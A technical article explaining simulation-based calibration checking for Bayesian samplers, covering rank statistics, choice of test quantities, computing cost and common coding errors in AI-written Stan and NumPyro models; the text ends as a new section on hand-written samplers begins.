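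The cumulative plot can reveal errors that a histogram misses. Talts and colleagues used SBC to test INLA, a fast approximation that replaces the sampler, on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya. With 1,000 simulated datasets, every bar of the histogram was inside its limits, but the cumulative plot showed slightly too many low ranks. They still judged the approximation good enough for a country with Kenya's prevalence of about 5%, but unsuitable for one with a prevalence of 0.1%.

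Säilynoja and colleagues compared the simultaneous band with specialised tests on samples of 100 ranks. The band did about as well on most kinds of deviation but detected ranks crowded towards the centre somewhat less often. The faulty temperature program produces this pattern, so a tester who suspects over-wide intervals has a reason to run more than 100 datasets.

A model with several parameters needs a plot for each one, and each extra plot adds a chance of a false alarm. With six parameters and a correct program, the probability that at least one parameter fails a test at the 5% level is 26%, according to the Gaia audit. *Amortized Transport-Map Likelihoods for Hierarchical Inverse Problems with Application to Wetting* (2026) reduces this risk by dividing 5% by the number of parameters and calling a parameter non-uniform only if it fails at that stricter level.

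### From Geweke's test to ranks

Testing a sampler against its own simulator goes back at least to Geweke's *Getting it right* (2004), which compares two ways of simulating parameters and data together. The first draws parameters from the prior and then data from the likelihood. The second alternates between updating the parameters with the sampler, given the current data, and drawing new data from the likelihood, given the current parameters. If the sampler is correct, both produce the same distribution, so the averages of any quantity should agree. Geweke used the test to find and correct errors in two published articles.

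Geweke's test needs only one long run, but the tester has to alter the sampler so that it replaces the data at every step. Cook and colleagues point out that this was impossible in WinBUGS, a popular program at the time, and that even where it is possible, people may prefer to test the version they will use. The run can also be slow, because the parameters and the simulated data limit how far each other can move in one step. In Cook and colleagues' simple example, Geweke's test took about four minutes and their own took one.

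Their method does not require changes to the fitting program. For each simulated dataset, they calculated the share of posterior draws below the true value. They then tested whether these shares were uniform between 0 and 1 by converting each share to the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, squaring the results and summing them. If the software is correct, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution.

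One of the errors Cook and colleagues planted in their sampler was to use a standard deviation in place of a variance. The prior for a mean had a standard deviation of 5, so the sampler's formulas should have contained 5², but they contained 5. Twenty simulated datasets were enough to expose the error, with a p-value of 0.002 after correction for the number of quantities tested. The ranking also helped locate the error, because only that mean and a ratio that included it had extreme results.

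But the theory behind the method assumed an unlimited number of posterior draws. With M draws, the share can take only M + 1 values, and a share of exactly 0 or 1 corresponds to a point infinitely far out on the normal curve. Daniel Simpson, a co-author of the paper that introduced SBC, recalls in *better check yo self wreck yo self* (2018) that he and his colleagues wanted to use the method to compare models in Stan and BUGS, and got bad results even for models they knew worked. Talts and colleagues solved the problem by counting draws instead of estimating shares. Their ranks are exactly uniform for any M if the draws are independent.

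Draws from an MCMC sampler usually aren't independent, because each one starts from the one before. If the sampler moves slowly, most of its draws may lie on the same side of the true value, and the rank will be close to 0 or M. The histogram then has spikes at its ends, much as it would if the posterior were too narrow, even though the sampler may be working correctly.

The usual remedy is *thinning*, which means keeping only every k-th draw. Talts and colleagues choose k from the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the correlated ones:

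effective sample size = N / (1 + 2 Σ ρₘ)

where N is the number of draws and ρₘ is the correlation between draws m steps apart. If 3,000 draws have an effective sample size of 150, the tester keeps every twentieth. If too few remain, the sampler has to run for longer. Spikes that survive thinning are strong evidence that the sampler isn't exploring the whole posterior.

The 2018 version of SBC also assumed that no draw equals the true value, which is reasonable for a temperature but not for a count or a yes/no parameter. Suppose a parameter is 0 or 1 with equal prior probability. When the true value is 0, no draw can be below it, so the rank is 0. At least half of all ranks will therefore be 0, even if the program is correct. Modrák and colleagues resolve ties at random. If 20 of 99 draws are below the true value and 30 are equal to it, the rank is a random whole number from 20 to 50. If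 the program is correct, the ranks are then uniform for discrete parameters too.

Modrák and colleagues also added the word "checking" to the method's name, because SBC only checks whether a program is calibrated. They call the number being ranked the *test quantity*. So far this has been a parameter, but they show that ranking other quantities as well can expose errors that the parameters alone would miss.

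### Why SBC is not a comparison with the prior

Many papers explain SBC using a different fact about Bayesian models. If we fit many datasets simulated from the prior and pool the posterior draws, the pooled draws have the same distribution as the prior. Talts and colleagues introduced SBC in these terms, and *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) still explains it that way. Comparing the pooled draws with the prior is a legitimate check, but Modrák and colleagues show that it isn't the same as SBC, because a wrong posterior can pass either check and fail the other.

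SBC compares each posterior with the true value that generated its dataset, whereas averaging the posteriors discards the information about which draws belong to which true value. The temperature example shows this difference. The table adds two invented programs that both estimate μ as half the sample average. A program can pass SBC with μ as the test quantity only if its reported standard deviation equals that of its errors. It can pass the averaged check only if its pooled draws have a standard deviation of 1, like the prior.

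| Program | Posterior mean | Reported standard deviation | Standard deviation of its errors | Standard deviation of pooled draws | SBC | Averaged check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.862ȳ | 0.371 | 0.371 | 1.00 | pass | pass |
| `normal(mu, 4)` | 0.610ȳ | 0.625 | 0.460 | 0.91 | fail | fail |
| Half the average, wide | 0.5ȳ | 0.843 | 0.539 | 1.00 | fail | pass |
| Half the average, narrow | 0.5ȳ | 0.539 | 0.539 | 0.76 | pass | fail |

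Comparing pooled draws with the prior would reveal no fault in the wide program, although its 90% intervals contain the true value 99% of the time. The narrow program passes SBC because its intervals correctly reflect how poor its estimate is. Modrák and colleagues suspect that wrong posteriors like the narrow program's, which only the averaged check would catch, are mostly contrived, and it is hard to think of a typing error that would produce the one in the table.

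Confusing the two checks can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. Talts and colleagues associate a hump with an averaged posterior that is wider than the prior. The `normal(mu, 4)` program produces a hump, but its averaged posterior is narrower than the prior (0.91 against 1) because the program pulls the estimates towards zero more than it widens the intervals. Someone who looked only at the pooled draws might conclude that the intervals were too narrow and widen them further.

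### What it costs

SBC needs S fits instead of one. If one fit takes two minutes on one processor core, 500 fits take about 17 core-hours. The fits are independent, so a 16-core machine could finish them in a little over an hour. Talts and colleagues ran their examples on computing clusters, with up to 10,000 datasets each, and none took more than a few hours. For a model that takes a day to fit, 500 fits would need 500 core-days, and the analyst would have to repeat them after correcting an error.

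Simulating more datasets (a larger S) makes the histogram less noisy. In the temperature example, a fifth of a correct program's ranks should fall in the two outermost bins. With 50 datasets, that is 10 ranks, with a standard deviation of 2.8. The faulty program would average about 4, a count that a correct program could produce by chance. With 500 datasets, a correct program should have 100 ranks in those bins, with a standard deviation of 9, and the faulty program would average 43, too low to plausibly be chance.

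Small errors take far more datasets to find. If a program reports a posterior standard deviation that is 5% too large, its 90% intervals will contain the true value 91.6% of the time. Detecting that difference at three standard errors would take about 3,200 datasets, or 107 core-hours at two minutes each. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which tests a model of how language models make decisions, used 999 datasets and found uniform ranks for all three parameters it examined. A test of that size would easily expose an error like `normal(mu, 4)` but could well miss a standard deviation that is 5% too large.

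Taking more draws per dataset (a larger M) makes each rank more precise. A correct program would put 10% of its ranks in the lowest tenth. The faulty temperature program would put 4.3% there with 99 draws per dataset and 5.6% with only nine. With nine draws, the hump would be flatter, and the tester would need about 1.7 times as many datasets to see the shortage in the lowest tenth as clearly.

Modrák and colleagues say that, in principle, a fixed amount of computing is best used when the number of simulated datasets (S) and the number of posterior draws per dataset (M) are similar. In practice, a small M saves little time, because a sampler spends much of its time warming up before it produces usable draws, and checking convergence takes the equivalent of at least 100 independent draws. They see little benefit in exceeding that minimum unless the analyst can run many thousands of datasets.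 Cook and colleagues had advised nearly the opposite, saving time by simulating fewer datasets while keeping the posterior samples large, but their method needed thousands of draws to estimate accurately the share of draws below each true parameter value.

The full run isn't always necessary. Cook and colleagues deliberately introduced an error into a sampler for grouped data, making it use the total number of observations instead of the number in each group. After a single simulated dataset, which took a few seconds, 15 of the 16 p-values were below 0.05. Cook and colleagues suggest stopping early when a result is that extreme. An analyst can therefore start with a handful of datasets, fix any errors they reveal, and run all 500 fits only after the program passes these first checks.

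## Which quantities should be ranked so that an error shows?

Some badly wrong programs pass SBC. The simplest one ignores the data and returns draws from the prior. In the temperature example, it would report a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 whether the measurements averaged −2 or 2. It still passes because SBC draws the true μ from that same prior, so the true value is equally likely to take any rank among the program's draws.

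*Discriminative Calibration* (Yao and Domke, 2023) calls this a known counterexample to rank-based SBC, and several earlier papers concluded that SBC could never detect such a program. Modrák and colleagues showed that this holds only if the tester ranks parameters alone, as almost everyone did. A test quantity that also uses the data can expose the program after a few simulations.

A parameter recovery study would also expose a fit that ignores the data, because the estimates would be the same for every dataset. In a thread on Stan's user forum, *SBC doesn't guard against ignoring (some) data/parameters*, one user suggests having the SBC software report the difference between each true value and the posterior median. This takes almost no extra computation, since the models have already been fitted.

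### Errors that cancel out

The ranks look uniform because the errors in different datasets offset each other. When the 25 temperature measurements average above zero, the true μ is above zero 88% of the time but only half of the program's draws are, so the true μ tends to rank high. When the measurements average below zero, it tends to rank low. Each case makes up half of the simulated datasets.

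Modrák and colleagues prove that if a test quantity's ranks are uniform overall but its distribution is wrong, the ranks must be non-uniform within some group of datasets. An error in that distribution can therefore go undetected by SBC on that quantity only when the deviations in different groups cancel out.

To put this formally, let q(x | y) be the probability, for a given dataset y, that no more than a share x of the program's posterior lies below the true value. SBC tests the average of q over all datasets:

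∫ q(x | y) p(y) dy = x  for every x from 0 to 1

The theorem says that the program has the correct posterior for the test quantity, given y, if and only if

q(x | y) = x  for every x from 0 to 1

The program that returns the prior meets the first condition but not the second. Half of its draws are below zero. If the measurements average 1, the probability that the true μ is below zero is 0.01, so q(0.5 | y) is 0.01. If they average −1, q(0.5 | y) is 0.99. SBC requires only that q(0.5 | y) average 0.5, as these two values do.

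Modrák and colleagues find that testing the ranks separately in different groups of datasets is impractical in most cases, because each group contains fewer simulations and each adds another test. They make an exception for an analyst who cares about only one kind of dataset. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) takes this further by checking calibration near the observed dataset.

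It is usually better to change the quantity being ranked. Suppose the tester ranks μ when the measurements average more than zero and −μ when they average less. Changing the sign reverses the order, so the low ranks in the second group become high and the errors add up instead of cancelling. For the program that returns the prior, 88% of the ranks are now in the upper half, and every simulation still counts towards a single test.

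A correct program fails only by chance, whichever test quantity is ranked, because the argument for uniform ranks in the previous section works for any function of the parameters and the data. But a badly chosen test quantity may miss an error.

### Ranking the likelihood

Modrák and colleagues recommend ranking the joint likelihood (the likelihood of the whole dataset) for general use. In the temperature example, values of μ closer to the sample average have a higher likelihood, so ranking them by likelihood ranks them by how close they are to that average.

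The simulated dataset from the previous section had a true μ of 0.80 and an average of 1.10, a distance of 0.30. Four of the nine draws from the correct posterior were further than that from 1.10, so the rank of the likelihood is 4. Nine draws from the prior might be

−1.6, −0.9, −0.5, −0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0, 1.5

Eight of the program's draws are further from the measurements than the true value is, so the rank is 8. A program that ignores the data will keep producing high ranks, because the measurements cluster around the true value, not around the program's draws.

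The table compares four programs, including the "narrow" one from the previous section, which passed SBC on μ even though it halved the sample average. The last column gives the average percentage of posterior draws that have a lower likelihood than the true value. This average should be 50%.

| Program | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | SBC on μ | Draws with a lower likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
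| Correct | 0.862ȳ | 0.371 | pass | 50% |
| Half the average, narrow | 0.5ȳ | 0.539 | pass | 70% |
| Returns the prior | 0 | 1 | pass | 84% |
| `normal(mu, 4)` | 0.610ȳ | 0.625 | fail | 69% |

Ranking the likelihood can also reveal errors with fewer datasets than ranking the parameter alone. The `normal(mu, 4)` program produces a hump in the ranks of μ that is hard to distinguish from chance with 50 datasets, but 20 are usually enough when the tester ranks the likelihood. Over 20 datasets, a correct program's average rank would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so 69% is three standard errors too high.

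### The ideal test quantity

Modrák and colleagues also prove that for every wrong posterior there is a test quantity that exposes it. If φ(θ | y) is the posterior that the program actually computes, that quantity is the density ratio

g(θ, y) = p(θ | y) / φ(θ | y)

The program passes SBC on g if and only if φ equals the correct posterior, except on a set of values with zero probability.

The proof depends on the errors in g having the same direction in every dataset. The ratio is above 1 where the program assigns too little probability and below 1 where it assigns too much, so true values fall where the ratio is high more often than the program's draws do. For any dataset, the true value's g therefore tends to exceed that of the draws. In the notation above, q(x | y) ≤ x for every dataset, so a surplus of low ranks in one dataset can never cancel a surplus of high ranks in another.

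Analysts cannot use this quantity directly, because it requires the correct posterior, which they don't have. But for some common errors, the ratio is simple. The correct posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so if the program returns the prior, the ratio is proportional to the likelihood. If the program leaves out one measurement, the ratio is proportional to the likelihood of that measurement. For `normal(mu, 4)`, it is proportional to the correct likelihood to the power ¾, which puts the draws in the same order as the likelihood. If the program uses the wrong prior, the ratio is proportional to the correct prior divided by the wrong one.

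Ranks depend only on order, so in the first three cases ranking the likelihood in question is equivalent to ranking the ideal quantity. There is generally no such formula for a sampler that fails to explore the whole posterior.

### Why no list of quantities is complete

The ideal quantity differs for each wrong program, and the tester doesn't know in advance which error to look for. So although SBC can detect any error in principle, no fixed list of test quantities can detect every error in a realistic model.

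Another theorem by Modrák and colleagues describes what a list can miss. Let t(y) be the part of the data that a program uses. This might be 24 of the 25 measurements, all of them rounded to whole degrees, or nothing at all. If the program computes the correct posterior given t(y),

φ(θ | y) = p(θ | t(y))

then it passes SBC on every test quantity that also depends on the data only through t(y). The program that returns the prior is the extreme case, where t(y) is the same for every dataset. It passes on any quantity that doesn't use the data.

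Reversing the sign of μ uses only whether the measurements average more or less than zero. A program could also use only this fact, reporting a mean of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.67 for any positive average, whether 0.1 or 2. It would pass SBC on μ and on the version with the reversed sign, but it would fail on the likelihood, which depends on the actual average.

Some errors can go undetected even when the likelihood is ranked. Modrák and colleagues show this with a model that has one yes/no observation and a uniform prior on the probability of "yes". If both the probability and the likelihood are ranked, a program must have the correct posterior median to pass (0.29 after a "no"), but the rest of its posterior can still be wrong.

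How much this matters depends on whether real mistakes produce such posteriors. In the same small model, a half-and-half mixture of the prior and the correct posterior fails the check even when only the parameter is ranked, so exact cancellation is easy to disturb. Modrák and colleagues also built a posterior whose errors cancelled between datasets with positive and negative averages. Ranking the absolute value of the parameter revealed the errors quickly, whereas ranking the joint likelihood took many more simulations. But they had to construct this example carefully, and they could not think of a plausible bug that a quantity like the absolute value would detect best. They describe this as anecdotal evidence that a few well-chosen quantities will catch most accidental errors.

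### How many simulations it takes

Modrák and colleagues measured how quickly different quantities reveal an error, using a model with two unknown means, μ₁ and μ₂. Each observation is a pair of numbers that vary around these means with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The prior for the means has the same standard deviations and correlation. There are three observations unless stated otherwise. Because the correct posterior has an exact formula, they could introduce errors deliberately and know that nothing else was wrong.

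They ranked each of the two means, their sum, difference and product, the joint likelihood, and the separate likelihoods of the first two observations. After each simulation, they tested whether the most extreme point on the cumulative rank plot was outside the 5% limit.

| Error in the posterior | Each mean on its own | Joint likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Equals the prior | passes | fails within a handful of simulations |
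| Ignores one of 3 observations | passes | fails after about 20 |
| Ignores one of 20 observations | passes | only a small discrepancy after 1,000 |
| Omits the correlation between the means | passes | fails, and is the first quantity to do so clearly |
| Adds a small random bias to each mean | fails eventually | fails noticeably sooner |

When the program ignored one observation of 20, that observation's own likelihood still revealed the error fairly quickly. In the temperature example, suppose a loop stops one step early and the program uses only 24 of the 25 measurements. On average, 51.1% of its draws have a lower joint likelihood than the true value, and distinguishing that from 50% at three standard errors would take about 6,100 datasets. If only the missing measurement's likelihood is used, the average is 54.2%, and about 420 datasets would be enough.

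The error hardly matters here, because it increases the posterior standard deviation only from 0.371 to 0.378. It would matter more if the missing measurement were the only one from a particular hospital or patient. Modrák and colleagues suggest also ranking the likelihoods of selected subsets of the data when the data-handling code is complicated.

The lost correlation is a different kind of error. The program draws each mean from the correct distribution but draws the two independently, so checking each mean separately cannot reveal the error. The error shows in the difference between the means, whose posterior standard deviation should be 0.32 but is 0.71 in the program's draws. It also shows in their sum, where the standard deviation should be 0.95 but is again 0.71. Mean-field variational inference, a fast substitute for a sampler, makes this error by design because it treats the parameters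 as independent.

*Coverage is not enough* (2026), a study of statistical methods for cosmology, still describes SBC as a good test of individual parameters, but one that can miss errors in the structure of the whole posterior. It uses TARP instead, which checks coverage in regions defined by their distance from randomly chosen points. TARP in effect ranks a distance that depends on all the parameters, so it fits the same framework. The study warns that passing these tests doesn't guarantee an accurate posterior.

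Combining parameters can also make a test more sensitive, as the example with a small bias shows. The bias in each mean had a standard deviation of 0.3, smaller than the posterior standard deviation of 0.5. The bias in the difference between the means had a standard deviation of 0.42, larger than the correct posterior standard deviation of 0.32. Ranking the difference therefore revealed the problem sooner than ranking either mean.

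### An off-by-one error in a Jacobian

Modrák and colleagues also tested SBC on a problem from Stan's user forum. A user wanted a parameter made up of K increasing proportions that add up to 1, such as 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Stan had no such parameter type, so the proportions had to come from one it did have.

One solution, which they call softmax, starts from K − 1 positive numbers in increasing order, v₁ to v₍K−1₎. It sets

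s = 1 + exp(v₁) + … + exp(v₍K−1₎)

and makes the first proportion x₁ = 1/s and each later one xₖ = exp(v₍k−1₎)/s. The sampler moves through values of v, but the prior applies to x. Equal steps in v correspond to unequal steps in x, so the program has to multiply the density by a correction factor, the Jacobian determinant. Without the right factor, the sampler visits some proportions too often and others too rarely.

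The derivation in the paper runs to about half a page of matrix algebra and arrives at

exp(v₁ + … + v₍K−1₎) / s^(K−1)

The correct exponent of s is K, because the derivation gives 2(K − 1) powers of s in the denominator and K − 2 in the numerator. Modrák and colleagues included the mistake on purpose, along with two correct solutions, and invited readers to find it before seeing the SBC results.

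They put each solution into a small model with four proportions, a Dirichlet prior (a standard distribution for proportions) and ten observations, each falling into one of four categories. The generator drew four proportions from the ordinary Dirichlet distribution and sorted them. This required no Jacobian, so the generator could not contain the same error.

The two correct solutions passed and softmax failed. The first proportion and the log prior density revealed the problem soonest, while the log likelihood was slow to do so. Changing the exponent to K made softmax pass too. They note that an informal look at the faulty program's results would probably not have revealed the error, because the estimates were only somewhat biased.

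The density ratio explains why the first proportion, x₁, worked so well. The faulty factor is s times the correct one, and s is 1/x₁, so the program's posterior is proportional to the correct posterior divided by x₁. The ratio of the correct posterior to the faulty one is therefore proportional to x₁. The tester's list happened to contain this ideal quantity because it included every parameter.

Dividing by x₁ gives too much weight to small values of the smallest proportion. In the simplest version, with two proportions, a Dirichlet(2, 2) prior and no data, the smaller proportion should average 0.31, but the faulty program gives 0.22. The error doesn't depend on the observations, so ranking the likelihood is a poor way to look for it. Modrák and colleagues recommend also ranking the log prior density when the prior may be wrong.

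They consider SBC most useful for this kind of problem, because the program requires difficult mathematics but the generator doesn't. The example also shows that a tester can check a model component in a small test case before building it into a larger model. In the same run, one of the other solutions produced the highest number of effective draws per second, and the corrected softmax produced the lowest.

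### The price of ranking many quantities

Ranking another quantity requires no new fits, so it is tempting to rank dozens. But each one adds to the risk of a false alarm, just as each extra parameter does. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, that risk is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Dividing 5% by the number of tests, the correction from the previous section, would mean testing each quantity at the 0.25% level, which makes real errors harder to detect. An error that shifts a result by three standard errors has about an 85% chance of being detected at the 5% level, but only about 49% at the 0.25% level. Restoring the 85% chance takes about 1.8 times as many datasets, which for the `normal(mu, 4)` program means about 37 instead of 20.

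These figures assume that the tests are independent, which is rarely true of test quantities from the same model. Modrák and colleagues report that quantities calculated from the same inputs tend to deviate from uniformity to a similar degree, so correcting for multiple tests is less urgent. A tester who sees one borderline failure among 20 can also retest only that quantity on newly simulated datasets, where a real error should show up again and a chance failure usually won't.

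It is safer to rank only a short list of quantities. Modrák and colleagues recommend ranking the individual parameters, the joint likelihood and perhaps a few other quantities by default. The extra quantities should be ones where an error is likely or would do the most harm. They might include products or differences of parameters if the analysis depends on how those parameters are related, or a specific prediction if the model was built to make it.

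Yao and Domke object that there is no method for finding the best quantity to rank and that a p-value doesn't measure how wrong a posterior is. They propose training a classifier to tell true parameter values from posterior draws. Each simulation supplies one true value and M draws, all paired with the same dataset. They train the classifier on some of the simulations and test it on the rest. If the program is correct, no classifier can do better than chance.

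The best possible classifier would base its answer on the density ratio, so this method in effect tries to learn the ideal test quantity from the simulations. It produces one overall test instead of 20. The classifier's accuracy gives only a lower bound on how far the program's posterior is from the correct one, because a poorly trained classifier may miss a real difference. The tester must also train and check the classifier, whereas ranking the likelihood takes a line or two of code.

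### Quantities calculated after the fit

The number that an analyst reports is often not a parameter but something calculated from several parameters after the fit. A mistake in that calculation can spoil the result even if every parameter is right. Sennhenn-Reulen (2025), in *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)*, gives an example from forestry. A model predicts how much a tree's diameter grows in five years from its current diameter, x, and the forest stand it belongs to. The expected growth of a tree in stand i is

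exp(β₀ + β₁x + γᵢ)

where γᵢ is the stand's deviation from the typical stand and varies between stands with a standard deviation of σᵧ. The forester wants the average growth at a given diameter across all stands.

The obvious method is to set γᵢ to zero, which gives exp(β₀ + β₁x). But this describes a typical stand and underestimates the average, because a positive γᵢ raises growth by more than an equally large negative one lowers it. The correct formula is

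exp(β₀ + β₁x + σᵧ²/2)

At the centre of the simulation's priors (β₀ = 0, β₁ = 1, x = 1 and σᵧ = 0.5), the first formula gives 2.72 and the second gives 3.08, so the mistake lowers the answer by 12%.

Adding the first formula to the list of test quantities would not reveal this. SBC would apply the same formula to the true parameters and to the posterior draws, so the ranks would be uniform. Sennhenn-Reulen therefore calculates the quantity both by formula and by simulation. In one version of the check, the tester simulates new observations from the true parameters, averages them, and ranks the average among the formula's values for the posterior draws. In the other, the tester applies the formula to the true parameters and compares the result with averages of observations simulated from the posterior draws.

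Sennhenn-Reulen ran 100 simulations, each with 500 observations in 20 groups. The formula without σᵧ²/2 passed only when compared with itself and failed against every simulated average. When applied to the posterior draws, the formula with σᵧ²/2 passed against averages from 200 new groups with one observation each, but failed against averages from 20 new groups. The average of 20 groups varies so much by chance that it poorly estimates the average over all possible groups. Because of this variation, the ranks are only approximately uniform even for a correct formula, and the tester needs to simulate enough groups to keep the variation small.

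A second example extracts the separate effects of two variables from a curved surface fitted to both. The code is long, and the answer depends on whether the analyst averages over the actual distribution of the other variable or weights all its values equally. Sennhenn-Reulen considered the deviations he found negligible in practice. But he used only 20 simulations, which would reveal a gross error in the code but could easily miss a moderate one.

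## Which errors in AI-written statistical code do the checks expose?

A recovery study or an SBC run compares the generator with the fitting program, so it can expose an error only if just one of them contains it. Xu and colleagues ran SBC by drawing both the parameters and the data from the program under test. That tests only the sampler, so the examples below assume a separate generator written from the model's specification.

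### Translation errors

An AI analyst has to turn a specification into code, and programming languages differ in their conventions. JAGS, an older modelling language, describes a normal distribution by its mean and its *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance. The temperature measurements have a standard deviation of 2, so their precision is 0.25 and a JAGS program would contain `y[i] ~ dnorm(mu, 0.25)`.

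If an AI analyst translates this into Stan as `y ~ normal(mu, 0.25)`, the program treats the measurements as eight times as exact as they are. The posterior standard deviation falls from 0.371 to 0.050, and the 90% intervals contain the true value in only 16% of datasets. A ten-bin histogram of the ranks has a very deep U shape, with about 44% of the ranks in each outermost bin instead of the expected 10%.

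Experts also confuse variances with standard deviations. In the first worked example of the paper that introduced SBC, Talts and colleagues give the prior and the measurement a variance of 1 each. The posterior variance is then 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.71, but the paper gives the standard deviation as 0.5. As a result, it says the true value is more than two posterior standard deviations from the mean, when it is about one and a half away.

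The exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, causes similar confusion. Stan's `exponential(b)` expects a rate (events per minute, say), while the function of the same name in Python's NumPy library expects the mean waiting time. If the generator uses NumPy with a mean of 5 minutes, a Stan program containing `y ~ exponential(b)` will estimate b at about 0.2. In a recovery plot, the points follow the curve 1/b instead of a straight line. A tester who simulated only b = 1 would miss the error, because the rate and the mean are then both 1. *AI4BayesCode* tries to prevent such mistakes by showing the user the model's formulas before it writes any code. If the description is ambiguous, it asks which convention the user means.

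A wrong *link function* is harder to notice in the output. Logistic regression converts a + bx into a probability with an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + exp(−(a + bx))). A faulty program might use a + bx itself as the probability and cut off anything below 0 or above 1. The S-shaped curve has a maximum steepness of b/4, so if the true b is 0.8, the faulty program will estimate it as about 0.2 at most.

Xu and colleagues planted a wrong link function in a logistic regression and a similar error in a model of counts. Their combined diagnostics caught only 26% of the link errors, because a program with the wrong link can still reproduce the mean and spread of the data. A recovery study compares the estimated coefficient with its true value, so an estimate wrong by a factor of four would be obvious.

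An AI analyst may also use one parameter where the specification has two. In *Best AI/LLM for help with creating Stan models*, a thread on Stan's user forum, a user posted a program that ChatGPT appears to have written. It contains these lines:

```
trend[t] ~ normal(trend[t-1], sigma);
y ~ normal(y_hat, sigma);
```

The same `sigma` sets how far the trend moves at each step and how noisy the measurements are. This is correct only if the two amounts are equal, and it's unclear from the thread whether the user intended that. Suppose the generator uses 0.1 for the steps and 1 for the noise, and each measurement is the trend plus noise. With a long series, the program would estimate `sigma` at about 0.75, which is wrong for both.

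Indexing errors connect data to the wrong parameter. ALPN Lab's *Debugging in Stan* lists them among the common mistakes. Suppose that eight laboratories each take 25 measurements, and each has its own true temperature difference, drawn from Normal(0, 1). In NumPyro the model might be:

```
theta = sample("theta", Normal(0, 1).expand([8]))
sample("y", Normal(theta[lab], 2), obs=y)
```

Python counts from 0, so the eight differences are `theta[0]` to `theta[7]`. If the data file numbers the laboratories from 1 to 8, the code matches measurements with the wrong differences. For example, it matches those from laboratory 1 with `theta[1]`, which belongs to laboratory 2. Laboratory 8 would need `theta[8]`, which doesn't exist, but the program doesn't stop because JAX, the library underneath NumPyro, returns the last element when an index is too large.

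For `theta[1]` to `theta[6]`, the 90% intervals contain the true value only 35% of the time, and the rank histograms are U-shaped. `theta[0]` isn't connected to any data, so its draws come from the prior and its ranks are uniform. To notice that fault, the tester would have to make a recovery plot or rank the likelihood of laboratory 1's data.

AI analysts often also write the code that cleans the data. Suppose one assumes that negative temperature differences are recording errors and adds a line such as `df = df[df.y > 0]`. If the true difference is zero, this removes about half of the measurements, and the program reports a difference of about 1.2 degrees. A recovery study exposes the error immediately, but only if the simulated data go through the cleaning code rather than straight to the Stan program.

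### Priors that differ from the specification

Suppose the temperature example specifies μ ~ Normal(0, 1), but the code uses a different standard deviation for this prior. The generator draws μ from the specified prior. The table shows the results for several coded priors. Its last column gives the average share of posterior draws that are further from zero than the true value, which should be 50%.

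| Prior in the code | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Coverage of 90% interval | Draws further from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal(0, 0.2) | 0.200ȳ | 0.179 | 28.6% | 13% |
| Normal(0, 0.5) | 0.610ȳ | 0.312 | 73.6% | 33% |
| Normal(0, 1), correct | 0.862ȳ | 0.371 | 90.0% | 50% |
| Normal(0, 2) | 0.962ȳ | 0.392 | 90.5% | 56% |
| Normal(0, 10) | 0.998ȳ | 0.400 | 90.0% | 59% |

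A prior that is five times too narrow cuts coverage to 29%, while one that is ten times too wide leaves it at 90.0%. Coverage depends on how an error affects the posterior, not on how wrong the code looks. The narrow prior pulls the estimates far towards zero and shortens the intervals. With the wide prior, the measurements almost entirely determine the posterior, and the intervals are slightly longer to match the slightly larger estimation errors.

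The wide prior still changes the posterior mean, which is 1.20 instead of 1.03 for measurements that average 1.2. Ranking μ would not reveal this error with any realistic number of datasets, but ranking the distance of μ from zero would reveal it with about 100. Modrák and colleagues recommend ranking the log prior density when the prior may be wrong, and ranking by distance from zero gives the same order in reverse.

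A missing prior behaves like a very wide one. *Common Stan Errors*, an appendix to an online course, lists it among the "silent" errors because Stan doesn't stop but gives the parameter a uniform prior over its whole valid range. If the line `mu ~ normal(0, 1)` is missing from the temperature program, the ranks of μ are exactly uniform, because the posterior intervals match the confidence intervals around the maximum likelihood estimate, which have the right coverage whatever μ is.

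Talts and colleagues call a mismatch between the generator's prior and the coded prior "not an uncommon mistake", even in languages like Stan. In their regression with the U-shaped histogram, described earlier, the coded prior was ten times narrower than the generator's. If the two priors had been swapped, the histogram would probably have looked almost flat.

A coded prior can also rule out values that the specification allows. Xu and colleagues planted such a prior, which limited the noise in a regression, σ, to between 0 and 0.4. If the generator draws a σ of 0.7, every posterior draw is lower, so the true value gets the highest possible rank. The histogram of ranks then has a spike at its right-hand end. The height of the spike is the share of true values above 0.4.

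Sometimes the specified prior prevents SBC. In the example session in *AI4BayesCode*, the system recommends the prior p(σ) ∝ 1/σ for a noise parameter. No generator can draw from this prior because its total probability is infinite. To run SBC, the tester would have to replace it with a proper prior in both the generator and the program.

### Missing Jacobian terms

Samplers work best with parameters that can take any value, so programs often replace a positive parameter such as σ with its logarithm. Stan does this automatically, and includes the required correction, if the program declares `real<lower=0> sigma`. The correction is the Jacobian term mentioned in the previous section. An AI analyst that writes the transformation itself has to add it:

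```
parameters {
  real log_sigma;
}
transformed parameters {
  real sigma = exp(log_sigma);
}
model {
  sigma ~ normal(0, 1);
  y ~ normal(0, sigma);
  // missing: target += log_sigma;
}
```

Without the last line, the program multiplies the correct posterior by 1/σ. A measurement exactly equal to the mean would contribute the same factor, so the program in effect adds one such measurement to every dataset. This lowers the estimate of σ by about 2% with 25 measurements, and by about 13% with three if the prior has little influence.

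The true σ tends to rank too high, so the histogram slopes upwards. By rough calculation, the tester would need about 500 datasets to detect this slope if each had 25 measurements, but fewer than 100 if each had three. Small simulated datasets are better for finding errors in priors and Jacobians, because the data in large ones outweigh these errors. Most errors in the likelihood, however, are easier to see with large datasets.

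The faulty solution for ordered proportions described in the previous section had the wrong exponent in a Jacobian term, and SBC exposed the error in the same way. *AI4BayesCode* checks Jacobian terms as part of its tests of AI-written samplers.

### Samplers written from scratch

Stan and similar languages supply a tested sampler. AI analysts can also write their own, which adds several ways to go wrong.

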